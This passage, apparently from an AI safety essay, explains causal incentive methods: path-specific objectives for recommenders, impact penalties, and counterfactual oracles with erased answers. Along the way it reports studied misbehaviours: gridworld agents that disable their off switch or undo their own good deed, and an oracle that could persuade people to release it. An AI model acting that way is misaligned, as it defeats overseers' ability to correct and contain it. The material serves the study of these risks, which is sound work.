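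These baselines are easier to check than the nested counterfactual they replace. If we draw each user's opinion at random from the distribution under feed d, feed c scores 0.6 whatever the coupling, because the draw is independent of the user's other characteristics. If we use the users' starting opinions instead, the score involves only one altered world. We could in principle measure either score by experiment if we could set people's opinions. But a random draw may give a user an opinion they would never have formed under feed d, so that score measures something somewhat different from the nested counterfactual.

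Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect on behaviour with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short path and earns 10. If a designer had thought to penalise pushing by 11, the total would have been −1.

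The person's position is the delicate state. An agent scored as if the person always stayed on the path gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path and earns 1. But it still responds to where the person actually is. In a second version, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. This opens the short path, and the agent takes it. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for accidental pushes.

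They also tested the method in a recommender simulation by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Neural networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most successful networks replace the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as legitimate to earn, and changed the score that decides which networks survive. Their policy baseline used random recommendations as the default.

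All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended. Krueger's own remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users, did worse in the long run. It slowed learning and drift at first, but eventually made the networks more accurate, and the drift increased.

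The simulated users' preferences kept drifting under every method, even with completely random recommendations, because the users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people more of the same topic, which speeds up the drift even when the recommender has no incentive to cause it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state be *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. If the posts a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them, the user's opinions are not stable, and a path-specific objective will not protect them. Impact measures address this case more directly because they penalise change whatever its purpose.

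### When one variable needs two values

In the graph with which we began, independent noise is enough to compute the path-specific score from experiments. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer works when the recommender acts over several steps. Loyalty shows why. The first posts affect a user's loyalty S, and loyalty affects later clicks directly. It also affects later opinions, since loyal users see more posts:

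```
D → S → U          (counted)
D → S → W → U      (excluded)
```

To score a new feed, we need the user's loyalty under the new feed for the upper path and the same user's loyalty under the default feed for the lower path. The score therefore depends on the joint distribution of loyalty in two conflicting worlds. Assuming independent noise does not determine this distribution, just as it did not for models A and B.

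Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, turn this into a general condition. Experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if a counted path leads from the decision to a later variable from which both a counted path and an excluded path lead to the outcome. They call this variable a *recanting witness* because, like a witness who changes their story, it must respond to one decision along the counted path and a different decision along the excluded one. If the noise terms are independent and each affects only one variable, experiments can identify the effect whenever there is no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem, but their paraphrase accidentally reverses the condition.

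A counterexample by Avin and colleagues translates easily into loyalty. Suppose that a third of users become loyal after the new feed and two thirds after the default. Favourable opinions go with loyalty. A user clicks if they are loyal, if they have a favourable opinion, or if a coin lands heads. Two models agree with these figures:

| User is loyal after | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
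| Both feeds | 0 | 1/3 |
| New feed only | 1/3 | 0 |
| Default feed only | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Neither feed | 0 | 1/3 |

The path-specific score uses each user's loyalty under the new feed and their opinions under the default feed. In the first model, every user is loyal after exactly one of the feeds, so everyone has a reason to click and the score is 1. In the second model, a third of users have neither reason, and half of them click because of the coin, so the score is 5/6. No experiment on feeds, loyalty, opinions and clicks can distinguish the two models.

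The condition also shows which paths a designer can safely leave out. In an example by Avin and colleagues, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so experiments cannot identify AZT's effect on survival with the antibiotic path left out. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so leaving out the painkiller path causes no such problem, because no variable has to take two values at once.

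Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can compute the score in a simulator, although the simulator's design then determines the coupling, as it does when a programmer replays an agent. Stronger assumptions about the real system can also help. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects are identifiable in linear models even when there is a recanting witness, but people's opinions probably don't respond linearly to their feeds.

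### Splitting the feed into parts

Another reply is to divide the treatment into components, as when the person and the agent in the shutdown example each get their own copy of the report. James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed this in 2010, starting from an example Pearl had used to explain why nested counterfactuals matter. Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and that the other substances in smoke do not affect blood pressure. The heart attack rate smokers would have with the blood pressure of non-smokers is then the rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes.

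Robins and colleagues point out that the second description needs no cross-world quantity, because it concerns an intervention that sets nicotine to 0 and the other substances to 1. Researchers can predict the result from an ordinary trial of smoking cessation if nothing else confounds blood pressure and heart attacks in the expanded model. When nicotine-free cigarettes become available, another trial can test the prediction. The method needs only one new component, because if we can remove the nicotine while leaving everything else about smoking unchanged, we don't need a separate intervention on the other substances.

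Statisticians call the results *separable effects*. For a recommender, we would need one part of the feed that affects clicks only by changing opinions and another that affects clicks without changing opinions. Suppose feeds c and d differ only in the slant of their articles and the placement of their links. We can show people a feed with the slant of d and the placement of c. If slant affects clicks only through opinions, and placement does not affect opinions, the share who click is the quantity we calculated earlier as 0.6. If the experiment finds 0.7, either something else confounds opinions and clicks or the assumptions about slant and placement are wrong.

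In a real feed, the features that attract clicks directly may not be separable from those that shape opinions. An article's subject does both, and it is hard to see how a designer could change one effect without the other. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes a similar difficulty with knee surgery. The artificial knee and the surgeon's skill are separate components, but both are likely to affect how fast the patient walks, so neither isolates the effect that works through walking speed.

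Loyalty matters again when there are several steps. The treatment affects it, and it in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. Breum and colleagues distinguish three cases for such a variable. Loyalty may respond to the part of the feed that shapes opinions, to the part that attracts clicks, or to a third part of its own, and the definition of the separable effect depends on which. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects cannot be interpreted as mediation when such a variable is present. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) notes that they remain well defined as long as the interventions on the components are well defined.

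These two positions are compatible. A company that tests a feed with its slanted articles removed learns what the altered feed would do, which may be enough to choose between feeds. The test does not show how many clicks the original feed gained by changing opinions.

A recommender also makes a long series of choices, and dividing each one into parts would be laborious. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) divides the treatment only once, at the start, and then records whether each later treatment follows the resulting protocol. The equivalent for a recommender would be to split its policy instead of each feed.

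### Inferring opinions from clicks

So far, we have assumed somebody can measure opinions. A recommender mostly records clicks, so its designers have to infer W before they can estimate an effect through it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this, and Carey cites its assumptions as one basis for estimating hypothetical clicks.

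The method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers that gives a value to every possible item. At each step, the user sees a selection of items and chooses one. The central assumption is that we know the *choice model*, the probability of each choice given the selection and the user's current preferences. We also assume that the user's next internal state depends on the current one and on the items shown, but we don't need to know how preferences change. A neural network estimates the user's current preferences from their history. The choice model converts this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and the network learns from the prediction errors.

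To forecast the effect of a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues let it select items for simulated users and repeatedly update the estimated preferences. The network may then receive histories unlike any in its training data, but they hope that data from many different recommenders will prepare it. In their own simulated environment, the learned model predicted preference shifts almost as well as a model that knew the true dynamics.

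What can be inferred about users' preferences from their clicks depends heavily on the choice model. Suppose a user stops clicking on political posts. They may have lost interest in politics, or they may just be tired of the subject this week. Under a choice model without fatigue, the drop in clicks implies a change in preferences, while under one with fatigue it might not. The clicks alone may fit both explanations equally well, but periodically asking users about their opinions would help decide between them.

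Even with a correct choice model, we still need the cross-world assumption. The model lets us estimate how preferences would be distributed under feed d, and how people with given preferences would respond to feed c. To obtain the nested counterfactual, we must also assume that whatever else affects a user's response to feed c is independent of the preferences that feed d would have given them. In the earlier example, this assumption again gives 0.6. The method makes the assumption more plausible if the user's history captures traits like curiosity, because independence then has to hold only among users with similar histories.

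### Incentive and intent

An instrumental control incentive concerns what the training objective rewards. We might also ask whether a particular recommender showed a feed *in order to* change someone's opinions. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intent in 2018, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of it for structural causal influence models.

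In the two-feed example, the recommender chose c over d with the intent to influence opinions if d would have done at least as well once the opinions were guaranteed to turn out as they do under c:

E[U_{D=d, W_c}] ≥ E[U_{D=c}].

If this holds, the effect on opinions accounts for the whole advantage of feed c. Feed c gives everyone opinion 1 and earns clicks from 80% of users, so the recommender intended to change opinions if at least 80% of people with opinion 1 would also click on feed d. If only 70% would, feed c has some other advantage, and its effect on opinions does not meet the definition by itself, even if there is an instrumental control incentive. Carey adds a converse test, which is met if feed c would do no better than feed d without its influence on opinions. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision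 through opinions to utility.

The calculations for intent use the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. A recommender that has learned which posts get clicks, but has no representation of opinions, cannot intend to change opinions in this sense, even if its training rewarded such changes. Another recommender may intend an influence it doesn't have. To apply the definition, an investigator has to find out what the system's model contains, including any assumptions about how outcomes in different worlds are related. Relying on the agent's model makes sense for assigning blame, but a user whose opinions have shifted may care little whether the recommender represented them.

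## A limit on how far users' opinions may move

A path-specific objective removes a recommender's reason to change opinions, but the opinions may still change. Some designers want to limit the change itself, whatever its purpose. An *impact measure* does this with a penalty on the distance between a variable's value under the agent's policy and its value under a baseline policy. Let a be the feed that the recommender chooses and d a baseline feed, such as one made up of inert posts that leave opinions alone. The recommender then maximises

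E[U] − λ E[δ(W_a, W_d)],

where U is clicks, δ is a distance between opinions, and λ is a positive number that sets the price of a change. As Carey notes, this gives the smallest expected distance possible for the level of clicks that the recommender achieves.

Carey draws the penalty in a twin network. If V stands for the user's original opinions and E_W for everything else that affects how they develop, the graph is

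```
chosen feed:     a → W_a ← V, E_W
baseline feed:   d → W_d ← V, E_W   (the same V and E_W)
penalty:         W_a → I ← W_d
```

The impact I has one parent in each world, so a SWIG, which shows only one altered world, has no place for it.

### The same shares, different people

Suppose there are two opinions, 0 and 1, and δ is 1 if a user's opinion differs between the two worlds and 0 if it doesn't. The expected distance is then the share of users whose opinion depends on which feed they see. An experimenter shows feed a to one random group of users and feed d to another. In both groups, half the users end up with each opinion. Two models fit this result:

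| Opinion under feed a | Opinion under feed d | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Choosing feed a over feed d changes nobody's opinion in the first model and everybody's in the second. Mixtures of the two models can produce any share of changed opinions in between. If 80% of users click on feed a and λ is 0.5, the feed's score can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. As with models A and B, assuming independent noise doesn't narrow this range.

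Carey suggests avoiding the problem by penalising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

Σ_w P(W_a = w) log [P(W_a = w) / P(W_d = w)].

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, as they are in both models, and positive otherwise. Each probability concerns one world, so the experiment above is enough to measure the divergence.

If 60% of users hold opinion 1 under feed a and 50% do under feed d, the divergence is about 0.02, and at least 10% of users must hold different opinions under the two feeds. The true share can be as high as 90%. An experiment like this can therefore show that a feed changes some people's opinions, but it can show that the feed changes nobody's only if everyone agrees under one of the feeds.

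Asking users for their opinions beforehand helps bound the share whose final opinion depends on the feed. Suppose that, under either feed, 90% of the users who started with each opinion still hold it at the end. Then 10% of users change their opinion under feed a and 10% under feed d, so the share whose opinion depends on the feed is at most 20%. If surveys show that feed d changes nobody's opinion, W_d equals V, and we can find the share by comparing each user's answers before and after feed a.

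### Two ways to leave opinions alone

Someone who asks a recommender not to change people's opinions may mean that each user should hold the opinion they would have held anyway. The expected distance measures how far the recommender falls short of this. An election regulator may care more about the balance of opinion in the electorate, which the divergence measures. In the second model, the recommender influences every user, but a vote would have the same result under either feed.

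The requirement about individual users is stricter, since if no user's opinion differs, the distributions can't differ either. But it can be too strict. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Comparing this run with the same run without the AI shows a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's impact should still count as low, because many minor events could have swung such an election. Many processes, including the weather, are so chaotic that almost any action has effects of this kind.

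They therefore compare probabilities. A signal switches the AI on after passing through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty is the most that the signal changes the probability of any combination of values for a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Since chance decides whether the signal gets through, conditioning on whether it does is equivalent to intervening, as it was with Armstrong's quantum measurement. Both probabilities are single-world quantities, but nobody can rerun the world often enough to measure them, so the AI has to estimate the penalty itself.

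That estimate depends on what the AI can predict. Serving apricots barely changes its estimate of Alice's chances if it cannot predict how the voter will react, but if it can, the two probabilities differ more and the penalty grows. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage because it helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. A compromise for recommenders based on the same idea is to compare distributions among users with similar histories instead of across the whole population. The better the histories predict a user's reaction, the closer this comes to comparing each user with themselves.

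### Impact without a motive

If a recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, it gains nothing by changing those opinions. But its best policy will still change them if the videos users already like to click on are also persuasive.

Carey calls this an *impact incentive*. It is present on W, relative to a baseline policy d and a threshold t, if every optimal policy a has

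E[δ(W_a, W_d)] > t.

An impact incentive is possible exactly when the decision can affect both W and the utility. The two effects can run along separate paths:

```
D → W
D → U
```

If the decision has no effect on W, then W_a = W_d in every run. If it has no effect on the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. Both arguments hold however the two worlds are coupled.

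Carey also describes the definition in words, as a test of whether optimality causes W to have a different distribution. This description and the formula give different results for the second model above. If feed a is the only optimal choice, the formula gives an expected distance of 1, although the distribution is the same as under the baseline. Carey leaves to future work a version that uses only the distributions from interventions. Such a version might cover Jessica Taylor's *quantilisers*, which limit how far an agent's policy can diverge from a trusted one.

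Impact incentives can also reveal an effect that instrumental control incentives miss when we redraw the agent. Carey considers a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on its future state, which affects the reward. If we treat only the part that picks the highest prediction as the agent, the future state is a side effect and the same program has no such incentive. An impact incentive is possible in both diagrams.

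### When the penalty gives a reason to interfere

Adding the penalty to the reward creates a new path from the recommender's decision, through opinions, to its utility. As Carey observes, the recommender then has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions the penalty is meant to protect, because it gains by keeping them close to the baseline. A path-specific objective removes this kind of incentive.

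Whether we want the recommender to control opinions in this way depends on the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several baselines in gridworlds, small artificial environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three penalties tested made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the person would otherwise eat it, which is an irreversible change. A recommender penalized for any departure from users' original opinions would have a similar reason to hide posts that might change their minds. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

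Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. This gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi, but it creates a different problem when the agent is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. With most of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A recommender could similarly persuade a user, collect the clicks and then persuade the user back to their original opinion.

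Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by asking what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and undoing it later brings no benefit. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so this penalty gives an AI driver no reason to avoid spilling it.

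Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers are worried about intentional manipulation. Under this objective, users can still discover new interests, and their opinions can drift. An impact measure is more appropriate when designers know how opinions should behave and want to prevent drift from any source. Carey's example is a recommender that suppresses posts by politically motivated creators who would otherwise lead its users to extremism.

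For this purpose, a fixed standard such as the user's original opinions, V, works better than W_d. If the creators also reach users outside the recommender, users would become more extreme under the baseline feed too, and a penalty for departing from W_d would give the recommender no incentive to counteract the shift. A fixed standard also avoids the cross-world problem, because the expected distance of W_a from V, or from any stated value, involves only one altered world.

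### Averaging before or after the comparison

*Relative reachability*, the distance that Krakovna and colleagues propose, compares the agent's current state with a baseline state. For each possible state s, let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can reach s from x, on a scale from 0 to 1. With N states, the distance is

(1/N) Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

This penalty is the average loss of access to other states. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

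Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline state case by case, so in an environment with chance events, its expected value can depend on how the two states are paired. This problem didn't arise in the gridworld experiments, because they used deterministic environments and a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. When each policy leads to exactly one state, comparing cases is equivalent to comparing distributions.

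Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that avoids the question even when chance plays a part. In *attainable utility preservation*, designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|.

Here Q_i is the expected total reward for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes the given action and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Each Q_i is an average within one altered world, so the subtraction needs no coupling. More generally, for any numerical outcome X,

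|E[X_a] − E[X_d]| ≤ E[|X_a − X_d|].

The left side compares single-world averages, and the right side is cross-world. If X is a user's opinion in our example, the left side is 0 in both models, while the right side is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, which its designers may have failed to write down. In their gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to avoid side effects. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because staying switched on increases an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents against an inaction baseline, those penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled their off switch, while those penalized for any change left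 it alone.

| Proposal | What it compares | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Impact measure in Carey's twin network | The same user's opinions under two feeds | Cross-world |
| Carey's alternative | Distributions of opinions under two feeds | Single-world |
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Probabilities with the AI on and off | Single-world |
| Relative reachability | Current state and baseline state in the same run | Cross-world if chance matters |
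| Attainable utility preservation | Expected values after acting and after doing nothing | Single-world |

None of these has become a standard definition. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency* and concluded that a formal account of low impact remains elusive.

### Tests with simulated users and language models

Carroll and colleagues applied the idea to recommenders, using simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Their objective function scores the items users choose by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender.

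| Value of the chosen items by | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Both recommenders learned to maximise their long-term score. The first drove users' preferences into one narrow region, while the second kept them closer to both baselines but got less engagement. The penalties worked almost as well when the recommender trained on a learned model of the users, with a total of 15.52 instead of 16.05.

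Carroll and colleagues average over the preferences that random recommendations might produce, so they don't have to match each user's two histories. Averaging wouldn't work for measuring the share of users whose opinion changed. In the two-opinion example, if we drew each user's baseline opinion at random, half of all users would appear to have changed their minds even if the two feeds were identical.

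According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. Some newer work limits side effects while the agent acts. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents and substantially reduced ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, while preserving the agents' reward.

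*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a less favourable trade-off among agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in "trap" cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of those who asked for help fell by the same seven percentage points. The designers had identified the harm in advance, so they didn't have to penalise every departure from a baseline.

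## An oracle that predicts as if nobody reads the answer

Path-specific objectives and impact measures restrain systems that choose what people see. A more drastic idea is to build an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle can still change the world through the people who read its answers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt because of the prediction. The prediction was correct, so an oracle trained for accuracy earns full reward.

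As with the recommender, the problem is one causal path, here answer → world → reward. For safety, the oracle should get no reward from how its answers affect the people who read them.

### Erasing the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a pessimistic assumption. At least one message that the oracle could write would persuade people to release it, and release would give it the highest possible reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the reason to send that message:

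1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. With some small probability, a random device erases the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until it can measure F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

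The accuracy reward is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers are scored, the oracle's best answer is E[F | erasure], which doesn't depend on o because nobody reads an erased answer. The oracle also can't increase its reward by writing a message that would persuade people to release it, because the reward is fixed at 0 if they read the message, and an unread message can't persuade them.

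Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody reads a forecast, range from 0 to 25. When people do read the forecast, a company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on answers that people read. An oracle scored on the answers people read could have eliminated its error for that company by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

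The design breaks down if people ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle must then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. If that answer is 6, the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle should answer 7.8. Suppose people keep asking identical oracles until they get an answer they can read. Each oracle's best answer is then 4.2 plus 0.6 times the answer people eventually read, and all of them answer 10.5. This is the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was meant to prevent, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking an erased question again.

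### Three diagrams of the design

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, and the reward compares the answer with the counterfactual outcome:

```
actual world:          answer → world
counterfactual world:  answer → reward ← world*   (the same answer)
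```

The answer still affects the actual world, but no path leads from the actual world to the reward. This diagram specifies the objective but not how to obtain the counterfactual outcome.

The diagram by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues follows the training procedure more closely. A biased coin selects one of two modes. In read mode, the reward is always 0, so no arrow points to the reward. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle receives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each mode lacks one link of the path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the oracle never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

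Holtman builds an oracle by the same method as the agent with the stop button, but moves the erasures into the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would score best in that world and shows it to people in the real one. No real answer has to be erased, but the learning system must predict what people do when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. One remedy is to erase some real answers as a form of exploration. Another is to use records of people who received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

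### Why one altered world is enough

The twin network makes the design look like a comparison between two worlds, but it needs only one. Let O be the oracle's answer, V what people see, and F the outcome. V is the answer unless an erasure E makes it blank, and X is whatever affects both the oracle's information and the outcome. The SWIG for the intervention V=blank is

```
X → O → V  |  blank → F_{V=blank} ← X   (the same X)
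        ↑
        E
```

The intervention comes after the oracle has chosen its answer, O, so O keeps its natural value. The graph contains both O and the outcome that would occur if nobody read it, and the reward depends only on these two. In the twin network, the two copies of O merge, and the actual outcome can be removed because the reward doesn't use it, which leaves the SWIG.

The erasure is random, so it is independent of O and F_{V=blank} together. In an erased episode, V is blank, and F equals F_{V=blank} by consistency. Therefore

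E[S(F, O) | erasure] = E[S(F_{V=blank}, O)].

The left side is the average score in the erased episodes. The right side is an average over all episodes, including those in which people read the answer, and measures how well the answers describe what would have happened if nobody had read them. This is a single-world claim with a natural value, so it needs no coupling.

The timing and randomness of the erasure both matter. If staff erased the answers that looked alarming, an oracle could influence which of its answers counted, much as a utility-indifferent agent gains by arranging when people press its off button. If the oracle could tell in advance that its answer would not be erased, its reward would be 0 whatever it said.

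This is not enough to settle questions about blame. Suppose the oracle gives each of many similar companies a 10% chance of failing within a month, and about 10% do fail in the erased episodes. Whenever lenders read a forecast of 10% or more, some withdraw credit, and 30% of the companies fail. The forecasts cause the extra failures even though the oracle has no incentive to cause them.

Whether one of these failed companies would have failed if nobody had read the forecast is a cross-world question. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, between 0% and 10% of all companies fail either way, so between none and a third of the failures would have happened anyway. The answer is exactly a third if a forecast never saves a company, and none if it saves every company that would otherwise have failed, for example by prompting an early rescue. More erasures would measure the 10% more precisely but would not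 narrow this range.

### What erasure costs

At an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions receives 100 scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure, with their scores added together, so each erasure yields more data. A higher erasure rate would also yield more data, but people would have to do without more of the answers.

The questions must have answers that a machine can check even if nobody has read the forecast. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle learns something useful only if someone still gives the treatment and reports the result when the oracle's answer is erased. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues mention the harder case of a plan for a healthy climate in a hundred years, where scoring the answer would take a century and bad advice would be harmful. The scoring system must also resist manipulation, since it receives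 every erased answer.

The least obvious drawback of this design is that it relies on generalisation. The oracle is scored only on episodes in which its answer is erased, but people use its answers from the other episodes. An oracle that cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart has to treat them alike. But if designers erase only answers to routine questions, to spare users inconvenience, a neural network could learn to answer those accurately and answer important questions in any way at all, without losing reward. To prevent this, designers must sometimes erase answers to important questions too.

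Selection outside the reward can reintroduce the problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways a system might come to exploit the effects of its predictions even if no training gradient runs through those effects. The system might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers or the market might select among many competing models. If customers keep paying for whichever oracle's published forecasts came true, they reward self-fulfilling forecasts, even if each oracle was carefully trained with erasure.

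### Forecasts for people who read them

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that an oracle's users should not ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. They know they will read it, so the forecast describes a situation they are not in. For example, an investor who is told to expect a profit of 6 and then makes 7.8 has reason to complain.

The objection is convincing for the investor but less so for someone who wants a warning. Suppose a plant has a 40% chance of an accident, and its operators will make repairs that reduce this to 1% if they read any forecast above 5%. A forecast of 40% stops being true once they read it, but it gives them a good reason to make the repairs. Holtman points out that predictions of risk ought to be self-negating in this way.

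For the investor, the natural alternative is a *self-consistent* forecast, one that remains correct after people have read it. If B is 1 when the event happens, a forecast p is self-consistent when

P(B_{V=p} = 1) = p.

An experimenter could estimate the probability on the left by announcing p in randomly chosen cases. As Heitzig recounts, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that correct public predictions can exist. Their proofs rely on people's reactions changing continuously with the forecast. The plant violates this condition, and it has no self-consistent forecast because any figure above 5% lowers the chance to 1% and any other figure leaves it at 40%.

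A more common problem is having too many self-fulfilling forecasts. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct once announced. The 0.8 is unstable, because a forecast of 0.79 would lower the chance to about 0.788, and someone who kept revising the forecast to match would end up at 0.1.

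Heitzig supplies a formula for the founder's reaction, from which we can work out how an oracle would fare if its reward depended on the answers people read:

| Forecast | Chance of success after people read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The oracle would do best by announcing certain failure or certain success, although neither forecast is self-consistent. *Joint Scoring Rules* similarly notes that optimal predictions are typically not stable on reflection when they affect the outcome. The score also gives the oracle no reason to prefer success to failure. Restricting it to self-consistent forecasts would not change this, because 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected error. Either way, the oracle would determine the startup's future for reasons unrelated to the founder's question.

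One workaround is to ask for a forecast conditional on how people react, since a prediction affects the outcome only through their reaction. The founder could ask for her chances if the investors stay and her chances if they leave. However, only one of the two happens, and investors who leave may know something the oracle doesn't. In that case, the forecast conditional on their leaving would differ from her chances if they were made to leave.

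### Answering with a set

Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice about which set to report. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it gives no answer. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is not enough. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and don't overlap, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives no information about the chance of success.

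He therefore asks for more:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Readers may act on only part of the set C. Whichever part they choose, the resulting chance must be in C, and C may contain nothing else. Enlarging C can only enlarge the right side of the equation, so by the Knaster-Tarski theorem there is a smallest solution, which is the oracle's answer. We can build it from the empty set by adding f(∅), then the reactions to every part of the set so far, and so on, including any limits that the process approaches. If people's reactions don't affect the outcome, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

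In the founder's case, Heitzig sets the chance without an answer at 0.4 and assumes that ambiguous answers pull the outcome towards that value. The smallest set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It includes the pessimistic forecast of 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because a process that starts at 0.4 never crosses the threshold at 0.8. A more even-handed rule, which requires the set to include every self-consistent forecast, gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

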